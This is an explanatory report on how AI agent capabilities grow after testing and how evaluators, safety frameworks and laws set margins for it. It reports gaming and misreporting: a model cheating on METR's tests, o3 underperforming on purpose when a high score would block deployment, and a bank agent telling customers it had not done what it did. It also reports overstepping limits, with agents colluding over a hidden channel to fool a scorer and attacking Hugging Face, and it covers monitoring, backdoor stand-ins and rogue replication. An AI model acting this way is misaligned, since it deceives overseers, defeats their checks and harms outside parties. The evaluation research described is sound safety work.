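Neither extreme measures Sol's ability well. Counting cheating as failure ignores the chance that Sol could have solved the task honestly had it tried, and counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post, although METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.)

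METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, but this evaluation did not vary them. The evaluation also does not show that reinforcement learning made Sol cheat. That explanation is plausible, since training rewards whatever passes the check, but Sol differs from earlier models in too many other ways to isolate the effect of training.

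### Reasoning about the test itself

A test of a model's behaviour is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, measured how often o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did this. They used alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it might misbehave, for example by falsifying a log to avoid a penalty. During one stretch of reinforcement learning, the share of responses whose chain of thought identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

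The two organisations first published this figure in September 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) investigated where the behaviour came from. The stretch of training was meant to improve o3's capabilities, came before any safety training, and contained no alignment tests. Because they compared versions of one model from a single run, they can attribute the rise to reinforcement learning far more securely than by comparing two released models. They report similar increases in more recent runs but haven't identified which rewards or tasks cause them.

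The model doesn't seem to have become better at recognising tests, as its accuracy in distinguishing transcripts of evaluations from those of real use did not improve significantly over the same period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training changed the model's tendency to think about tests but had little effect on its ability to detect them. This resembles the way training in mathematics amplifies solutions a model could already produce.

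They also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention. In the log test, metagaming grew steadily through training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this growth, because the reasoning stayed about the same length. In another test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training, but there was no significant increase in a version where a low score would block deployment.

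More metagaming did not consistently go with better or worse conduct. Between the end of this stretch and o3's release, metagaming in the deployment test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of responses, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The model also had other training in this interval, including safety training, so these later changes don't have a single known cause.

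### The scaffold and a bank's rules

A scaffold can change how a model behaves even when its weights stay fixed. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. Each model handled the same 156 cases in each of five scaffolds: a fixed pipeline where the model makes one structured decision, a loop with tools, a loop where the agent must search for the bank's rules, a loop with a long customer history, and a loop where a second copy of the model reviews every action. A case counts as correct if the agent takes every required action and no forbidden ones.

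| Model | Lowest share correct | Highest share correct | p-value for any scaffold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 82.1% (rules by search) | 93.6% (reviewer) | below 0.001 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 84.6% (tool loop) | 92.9% (reviewer) | 0.003 |
| gemma-4-31b | 89.7% (rules by search) | 93.6% (pipeline) | 0.07 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 87.8% (rules by search, long history) | 89.7% (reviewer) | 0.92 |

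The scaffold clearly affected two models, had a doubtful effect on the third and had no detectable effect on the fourth. Of the four, the Qwen model complied most with a reviewer and least when it had to search for the rules. The evidence that the scaffold's effect differs between models is only suggestive, since the direct test gave p = 0.07. Huyut also cites a study of six models in which the scaffold explained just 0.5% of the variance in safety scores, although individual models reacted strongly. Interactions between model and scaffold therefore seem to matter for conduct, as they do for coding.

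The agent here often broke rules by mistake rather than willingly. In more than half of the 287 episodes with a violation, it cancelled a credit agreement that the rules did not allow it to cancel, commonly because it had miscounted the days since the customer signed. No scaffold fixed this problem, and the reviewer probably made the same mistake. Elsewhere, the reviewer cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. Telling the agent that the customer was impatient and that the bank valued satisfaction made no significant difference.

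A scaffold can make an agent appear to lie. In 26% of the episodes with a violation, the agent told the customer that it had not taken an action it had just taken. The share was highest in the pipeline, at 41%, where the model writes its list of actions before its message. In several cases, the model corrected its arithmetic halfway through the message, after it had already listed the forbidden action. The customer still received false information about their account, but someone reading only the result could mistake an uncorrected error for deception.

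### Many agents with a shared channel

In July 2026, OpenAI ran hacking exercises with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the agents had exercises that could not be solved as intended, and they collaborated on ways to fool the automatic scorer. The attack grew out of this effort and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

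The shared channel let rare discoveries spread between agents. If 1,200 agents work separately and each has a 0.1% chance of finding something, there is a 70% chance that at least one will, but on average only about one agent benefits. If they share a channel, all of them can benefit. In July, one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, another reproduced it, and hundreds of agents then left other work to join the attack.

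Agents also ran experiments that risked their own exercises to inform the others. A lone agent would gain little from this, because its run might end before it could use the result. Some agents assigned tasks to others, and one sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The channel preserved knowledge after the agent that produced it stopped running, so it acted like an unplanned addition to the scaffold, a memory that all the agents shared.

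It also seems to have affected what agents were inclined to do. Of 533 agents that had been using the channel for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. In their chains of thought, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task. They justified joining by saying that the attack would be useful to the group's research and that they should help their peers.

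But nobody ran the same agents on the same exercises without the channel, so the incident was not a controlled comparison. Wijk and colleagues believe that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones, even with a very long run. They add that more experiments would be needed to judge how hard those milestones were, and that coordination may sometimes have distracted the agents from their goal. Agents duplicated work and came into conflict. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period under investigation. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes.

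The role of reinforcement learning is unknown. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model that the investigators could not query, and their work did not cover its training. One researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted one another's requests. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

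### Which results have a known cause

| Result | What differed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Longer hacking tasks solved with more tokens | Token budget | Longer runs, with help from a scaffold that condenses history |
| More or less compliance with bank rules | Scaffold | Scaffold, clearly for two of four models |
| Evaluation awareness from 2% to 20.6% | Stage of one training run | Reinforcement learning, though not which part of it |
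| Time horizon from 11.3 to over 270 hours | Scoring of cheating | Scoring rule, with no change in the agent |
| Progress from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and its newer checkpoint | Undisclosed changes to the model | Unknown |
| Coordinated attack in July 2026 | No comparison group | Unknown |

Hacking ability responds to longer runs and better memory much as coding and game-playing do, and its gains can look just as abrupt when a test counts only completed attacks. There is less evidence on behaviour, and it is less consistent. Only one behavioural change has been securely linked to reinforcement learning, a steep rise in how often a model's reasoning referred to being tested. The model's ability to recognise a test did not improve to match. A tendency can therefore change a great deal while the related ability, as measured, stays the same.

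## How should safety evaluations allow for gains made after the test?

A developer usually tests a new model for dangerous abilities before release and uses the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Six months later, people may be running a more capable agent built on the same weights. The models AISI tested completed much longer hacking tasks when given more tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled after OpenAI changed two settings. The developer may also train the model further, and customers may write better scaffolds. If the weights are public or stolen, anyone with enough computing power can do all of this without the developer's knowledge. Safety evaluators therefore have to estimate what the model could do after later improvements.

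### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR made an early direct measurement of such improvements in 2024. It gave versions of GPT-4 a set of 195 agent tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and answering difficult science questions using a browser. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
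| June 2023 release | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | METR's most elaborate | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training produced the first gain, which METR puts at 26 percentage points (the rounded scores differ by 25). Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold had a similar effect. METR's own work on prompts and tools added eight points, a gain that was not statistically significant. In the most elaborate scaffold, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of GPT-4 trained on 8,947 human ratings chose one.

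METR concluded that testers should train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they evaluate it. It also concluded, more tentatively, that making an agent dramatically more capable is not easy once its developer has done this training competently.

Neither gain is a precise estimate. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the purely pre-trained model, so its 5% probably understates what that model could do. METR also included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on a few of them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents at about that level. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, so someone with the weights might have gained much more than eight points.

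### What reasoning models changed

METR's reassuring result covered better prompts, better tools and more computation per step, but not a new kind of training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models such as o1 gained about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have given them. That estimate comes from science and mathematics tests, so it doesn't show how much better the models became as agents.

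According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 had a time horizon of about 35 minutes on agent tasks, compared with 33 for DeepSeek-V3, though the gap between GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview was much larger. R1 sometimes invented the output of a tool it had not called, and it was bad at recovering from mistakes. METR suspected that basic training for agent work could make R1 significantly more capable. If so, the 35-minute figure was a poor guide to what others could soon do with the published weights.

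Newer agents also make better use of long runs. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max kept improving up to about 5 million tokens and improved only modestly after that, and AISI's more recent hacking agents were still improving at 100 million. The tasks differ, so these figures don't form a clean trend. But an evaluator who based an allowance on GPT-4 would have assumed that extra tokens added almost nothing.

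### How to build a safety margin

A safety margin is the gap that a developer leaves between a model's measured ability and the level that would require stronger safeguards. Its size depends on who might improve the model and what the developer plans to do with it. METR (2024) proposes separate thresholds for storing the weights, using the model inside the company, deploying it and building an improved version. A company that runs the model on its own computers has to consider improvements by its staff, its customers and anyone who steals the weights, while a company that publishes the weights has to consider improvements by anyone for as long as the model is in use.

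The budget for each attempt also depends on the expected user. METR's protocol allows at least twice the cost of human labour on the task. It did not require more, partly because agents in 2024 seldom made good use of larger budgets. Testers of hacking ability can no longer assume that agents will use extra money poorly, at least when the likely attacker is well funded.

The testers then improve the agent on a development set of tasks and keep other tasks back for the final measurement, so that they don't tune the scaffold to the test itself. They should also try several scaffolds and use the best. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold but less than an hour in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, but METR would probably have seriously underestimated the model if it had tested it only in Codex.

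METR (2024) sorts agents' failures by how they could be fixed. A "spurious" failure has an easy, general fix, as when a faulty scaffold cuts off the instructions. A "real" failure, such as a mistake about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. In a "tradeoff", the fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others, as when an agent told to check every step may run out of tokens. Testers correct spurious failures even in the final test, or count those runs as successes, because another team could easily fix them too. They try to fix real failures during development, but any that remain in the final test count against the agent.

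Sorting failures into spurious and real ones can change the result a lot. When METR classified 152 failed runs by GPT-4o agents, it judged 51% spurious and 45% real, so about half the failures gave little reason to think that GPT-4o lacked the ability. The sorting also depends on judgement, and a tester who wrongly calls a failure spurious will overestimate the model's ability.

METR's protocol uses the upper end of the 95% confidence interval as the final measurement. If that is above the threshold, the evaluators either run the tasks again, with a correction for choosing when to stop, or treat the model as having crossed the threshold. They then add a margin for later progress and set a date for the next test. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they consider the margin sufficient. Another team can check the first claim by trying to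 beat the score, and later results can show whether the margin was large enough. METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company runs an agent on its own computers and sells access to it. The company has decided to add stronger safeguards before the agent's time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 40 hours. The figures in this example are invented.

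| Step | Figure | Adjusted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate on held-out tasks | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| Better elicitation that a rival team could already manage | × 1.5 | 13.5 hours |
| Six months of progress, doubling every six months | × 2 | 27 hours |

After *t* months, the adjusted horizon is 13.5 × 2^(*t*/6) hours. It reaches 40 hours when

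*t* = 6 × log₂(40 / 13.5) ≈ 9.4 months

If a new test takes one month and installing the stronger safeguards takes two, the company has to start testing again by about month six. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, it reaches the limit after 6.3 months, and the company has to start testing within a little more than three months.

The same measurement leads to a different decision if the company wants to publish the weights. It can't withdraw them when a later test gives a worse result, so it has to allow for the whole period in which people will use the model. Three years at the slower rate means six doublings, or an adjusted horizon of 864 hours. The agent could therefore be safe enough to sell for the next six months, but its weights could be much too risky to publish.

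A poorly chosen token budget could also use up the whole margin at once. If the company's customers could match the six- or sevenfold gain that AISI got from more tokens, the 9 hours would become at least 54, even without any new techniques.

METR's checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggest that the factor of 1.5 for better elicitation is a plausible size. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Under the most generous treatment, which also counted successful cheating as success, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, almost double the original estimate.

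### Where the allowance for progress comes from

Testers can base the allowance on the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement. Using figures from Davidson and colleagues, a tester could treat the model as if it had been trained with five or twenty times as much compute, even though fine-tuning for such techniques typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. To convert this increase in compute into a score, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests running the same tests on smaller models and fitting a curve of performance against effective training compute.

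This makes the assumptions explicit, but the inputs are weak. Most of the gains were measured on ordinary benchmarks, and they vary greatly between tasks. Eli and Joel worked with SaferAI, a risk-assessment organisation, to try to estimate how fast these gains grow over time, but concluded that the data were insufficient. Researchers know little about how well several enhancements combine. If two enhancements each give a fivefold gain by fixing the same weakness, the combined gain may be much closer to fivefold than to 25-fold.

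An average of past gains also tends to miss the rare large one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the compute multipliers that companies discover. Many are about 1.2-fold, some are twofold and a few are tenfold. A single tenfold discovery is worth nearly thirteen of the small ones, so a year without one would give a misleadingly low estimate for the next. (Amodei's remark is about AI development generally and isn't limited to improvements after pre-training.)

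Another method extends the trend in time horizons. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2025, METR used this trend to judge whether OpenAI's development over the next six months might become dangerous. METR repeatedly resampled its data, each time estimating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models. It also moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR took as the worst case. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours.

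Estimating both quantities together avoids the invented example's multiplication of one worst case by another. But the trend comes from successive new models, many with new pre-training, so it suits a forecast of a developer's next model better than a forecast of what others could add to existing weights. METR's calculation also assumed no major breakthrough and relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR could not verify, including that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

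Later results have partly tested the forecast. METR's standard estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made in June 2026, was 11.3 hours, within the 13-hour bound projected for April. But the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval is well above that bound, as are the estimates that score Sol's cheating differently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, had a horizon above 16 hours. METR's projection covered only OpenAI, so Mythos Preview doesn't refute it, but a regulator who had applied the 13-hour figure to the whole industry would have set the margin too low.

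The underlying measurement has also become less reliable. Counting cheating as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by about 40%, but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's about 24-fold. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Until METR has more long tasks, extrapolations from the latest models will start from a very uncertain estimate.

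### Testing a more dangerous stand-in

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a method that needs less forecasting. The developer replaces every person or model it doesn't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, and measures what the stand-in can do. For example, 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone terrorists, if the contractors outnumber the likely attackers and are more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the real attackers probably can't either.

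The stand-in can also be a model. Suppose the developer fears an agent might secretly insert security holes, or backdoors, into the company's code. Researchers prompt or train a version of the agent to insert as many as possible while the company's monitoring is running. The number that go undetected is a cautious estimate for the real agent, which may not be trying to insert any.

This works only if the stand-in is more dangerous. A model that deliberately hides an ability might keep hiding it during training. In tests with planted abilities, training usually recovers them but sometimes fails. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer who trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training never penalises the underperformance. The model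 may also be best at strategies that no human would think to demonstrate.

A red team also cannot represent the whole machine-learning research community. If published scaffolds or training methods improve radically after a test, users may be able to get more out of the model than the red team did. Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating the tests as methods improve, in addition to making forecasts. Repeating the tests helps as long as the weights stay on secure servers, because the developer can then still add safeguards or withdraw the model.

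If the developer hosts the model, combining a strong stand-in with frequent retests seems most defensible, because the developer has to forecast only as far as the next test. If the developer publishes the weights, it has to forecast years ahead, and none of these methods can do that reliably. It would then need either a very large margin or good evidence that the model lacks some ability that later users couldn't easily add.

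### What frameworks and laws require

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test models and when they add safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded these frameworks on several criteria, including how clearly they explain their treatment of post-training enhancements. One developer received 25% on that criterion. Its framework says the company "may" test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate, but does not commit to either. The graders wanted to know which enhancements the company had tried and what forecasts it had made.

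The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and inadequate elicitation, and to update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to explain how they decide when a modified model needs new public disclosures, but largely leaves the choice of trigger to them.

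Outside evaluators are also moving towards repeated assessment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists risk-assessment exercises in February to March and August to October 2026, in addition to tests of individual models. It recommends examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Regular assessments could detect improvements between releases.

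Laws often use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law sets the threshold at 10^26. Both count post-training as well as pre-training. The EU act's recitals mention fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and the California law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.

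Counting post-training compute makes little difference. R1's post-training used 5.5% as much compute as its pre-training. At that ratio, a model that had used 90% of the permitted compute in pre-training would reach only about 95% after post-training, however much more capable it became. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat an outsider who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A post-training run on the scale of R1's would fall far short of that, and a new scaffold uses no training compute.

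Total training compute doesn't always rise from one flagship model to the next. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 60-fold fall each year. The estimate depends partly on subjective weights and is at the high end, but if it is right, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year from now, which is below both legal thresholds. A compute threshold can identify models that clearly need testing, but a model below it may still need a test, especially after its developer changes the training or the scaffold.

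## Do such jumps mean that dangerous agency will arrive suddenly?

Retesting a model every few months protects people only if its abilities don't grow too much between tests. Suppose the best agents have a time horizon of 10 hours, and the horizon doubles every seven months. After six months it is 18 hours. If the doubling time falls to four months, it is 28 hours. If the doubling time stays at seven months but a new training method multiplies the horizon by five overnight, it is 50 hours the next day and 91 hours after six months. Testers have some months to notice that their forecast was too low if the doubling time shortens, but none if the horizon jumps overnight. Most of the famous jumps, however, are jumps on a single test, which is a poor guide to how fast agents are becoming dangerous.

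### A steeper slope on broad measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. A later Epoch AI page reports that since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among models that don't reason before answering.

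The change was mostly a faster rate of progress. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on release, almost seven points above the best earlier model's 130.0. That jump equals about a year of progress at the slower, earlier rate. Reasoning models then gained another 26 points over the next 21 months, so the faster rate soon mattered far more than the initial jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more formally. It fits eight growth curves to each of four measures and checks how well each curve predicts the results of models released later. On three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact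 growth rate is uncertain.

The timing doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Within a few months, developers also increased reinforcement learning and the computation used for each answer, and a timeline can't separate the effects of these changes. The index also sped up five months before o1-mini came out.

Models that don't reason first sped up too. In Epoch AI's table, their best score rose only from 126.2 to 127.6 between March 2023 and April 2024, then reached 137.6 by February 2025. That is a change from about 1 point a year to about 11. Either something besides reasoning also improved, or the year after GPT-4 was unusually slow. (GPT-4's own score has a 90% interval nine points wide, so the early rate is very uncertain.)

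Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, though the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be weaker for kinds of agency that are hard to check. Hacking is probably not one of them, because an agent can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

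### One benchmark and the index

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, and GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, scored 62.7%. But on Epoch AI's index, Astra scored 167, which was close to the existing trend. Claude Fable 5 led the index in June with 162.5, and three months of growth at 14 points a year would bring that to about 166. Astra was about a point above this, well within the uncertainty for a single model.

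The statistical model that Epoch AI uses for its mathematics measure helps explain how this can happen. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. With *a* = 1, a model succeeds 5% of the time when its ability is three units below the difficulty and 95% of the time when it is three units above. If all the questions in a benchmark are about equally difficult, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly, even though ability grows steadily. An index covers many levels of difficulty, so these rises happen at different times and largely average out.

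Averaging can also hide a real leap. If only a few of the benchmarks in an index involve finding security holes, a model could become much better at finding them without moving the index much. So steady growth in the index is good evidence that abilities in general aren't leaping, but weak evidence about any particular dangerous ability.

### A faster pace inside one company

Public indices also leave out models that companies haven't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range: 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration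 to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considered that share very uncertain. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Progress that looks like a sudden jump to the public may look gradual to people inside AI labs, who can also see unreleased models. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but that the unreleased models show the faster pace continuing.

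Some of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up. Anthropic's best model was three points behind GPT-5 in Epoch AI's table in September 2025, while Claude Fable 5 led the field the following June. A company that overtakes its rivals can speed up without the whole frontier speeding up as much. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

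### What an extrapolation can miss

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists extrapolation as one of the inputs to its regular risk assessments, alongside capability tests, real-world effects and information from companies. The assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used an upper bound of 20 hours for the next six months.

To judge the risk, METR asked what an agent with a 20-hour horizon could do. Such an agent would still fail more than half the time at longer jobs, such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by playing it. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be only about a quarter as long. METR considered two dangers, the first being that AI might make AI researchers more than ten times as productive. METR thought this unlikely while people still had to review the code closely, because in at least some areas the review alone takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.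 The second danger was "rogue replication", in which agents acquire computers and money and resist being shut down, which would require much greater reliability against active opposition. METR had also found that agents did worse in messy real settings than on its benchmark, so it treated the projected horizon as a rough upper limit on practical ability.

METR still could not rule out a break in the trend. It resampled past results to estimate how uncertain the growth rate is, but assumed each time that growth would remain exponential. A new training method or an exceptionally large increase in compute could change the trend, and data from before the change wouldn't show it. METR had also been making such projections for only about eight months.

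So far, horizons seem to have kept growing exponentially, though the pace has been hard to predict. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-term trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised the estimate to 24 in case growth had sped up. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If that is right, the forecast was too low even though the trend had not visibly broken. Even when exponential growth is steady, a small mistake about its rate can lead to a large surprise.

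For the same update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgement. Its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. His data cover internal AI use at OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, and real use depends partly on which tasks employees choose to delegate. But if Naam is right, a jump on a benchmark may lead to a much smaller change in what agents can do over weeks of unsupervised work.

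### The overhang debate

An overhang is untapped ability that existing models could show soon and cheaply once someone finds the right technique. If a large overhang exists, a new scaffold could suddenly make agents built on any compatible model more dangerous, without any new training.

People who expect a large overhang point out that companies start on the next model before anyone has thoroughly explored the current one. After GPT-3's release, people kept discovering abilities it already had. In three years, people will probably know much better ways to use today's models, even if nobody can name them now. A safety rule triggered by a model's measured ability might therefore take effect too late.

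Sceptics reply that people have worked on scaffolds for years and gained little compared with waiting for better post-training. For example, METR's prompts and tools improved GPT-4 much less than OpenAI's post-training did. Sceptics also say that models often fail because they reason badly about something unfamiliar, such as a complicated codebase, and a scaffold can't easily fix this. The techniques that help are often specific to one task and take human effort to develop.

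One test of the sceptics' view is whether the best models from a year ago could match today's if people used every technique now known. The answer seems to depend on the task. A better scaffold greatly improved results on ARC-AGI-3, but code-repair scores usually differ by only a few points between mature scaffolds.

Reasoning models are the best evidence against the sceptics' view. In early 2024, one could have made the same argument from disappointing scaffolds and concluded that little was left to gain, yet R1-Zero's leap in mathematics soon followed. Whether that skill was latent or new, existing models could acquire it quickly and cheaply. Evidence that one kind of technique has stopped helping is therefore weak evidence about other kinds, especially new training methods.

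It is less clear how much overhang remains. Developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning, which should bring out most of what a model can do on tasks like those in its training. Models may have more hidden ability on messy tasks that can't be checked automatically. One cautious way to set an upper limit is to assume that better elicitation could make a model as good at messy tasks as it already is at checkable ones. On that assumption, Astra could do week-long projects that need judgement, which isn't very reassuring.

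Larger token budgets are another possible source. The six- or sevenfold gain that AISI measured on hacking tasks equals ten or eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months. A well-funded attacker could afford the extra tokens. The overhang might also grow if future models recognise tests and deliberately underperform, because testers would then elicit less of what the models can do.

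### Christiano's case for early agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped start the evaluation team that became METR, used the overhang argument in 2023 to defend working on language-model agents early. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. He argued that if they invested only millions in turning those models into agents, a backlog of easy improvements would build up. Once agents became profitable, companies would quickly invest more and make those improvements all at once, when models were stronger. If companies developed agents earlier, they would make some of these improvements while models were still weak.

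Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents in 2023 would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also thought an extra day would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because researchers could then study more relevant failures. On these numbers, the half day gained later is worth about as much as the day lost in 2023. A later slowdown of 0.9 days would give a net gain worth about 0.8 of a 2023 day, while no slowdown would leave a net loss of one day. He was therefore ambivalent about this part of the case, although he thought the value of extra time for policy might be even higher.

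Christiano's other argument made him tentatively favour better agents. If an agent works through steps that people can understand, it can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and people can inspect or interrupt the steps. Critics expected developers to train agents directly on whole tasks with reinforcement learning, which would make their behaviour harder to audit, but Christiano expected such training to add little.

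The critics were closer to the truth. Reinforcement learning became a major source of gains, and METR caught agents such as GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests. Christiano had thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious cheating appeared. Many models still write out their reasoning, so some of the safety advantage remains. Christiano's point about neglected improvements has held up better. Mature coding scaffolds now perform about as well as one another, as one would expect after many developers have made the easy improvements.

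### Who unlocks the ability

How sudden a jump is, and whether anyone can undo it, depends on whether the ability was latent and on who brings it out. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Ability | Unlocked by | How fast it could appear | Who would see it first | Could anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | Developer | Days, through a software update | Developer, if it tests the update | Yes, until others copy the method |
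| Latent | Outsiders | Days to weeks | Outsiders | Only if the developer hosts the model |
| Newly trained | Developer | Weeks to months | Developer's staff | Yes, unless the weights have leaked or been published |
| Newly trained | Outsiders | Weeks to months | Outsiders | Not if they have the weights |

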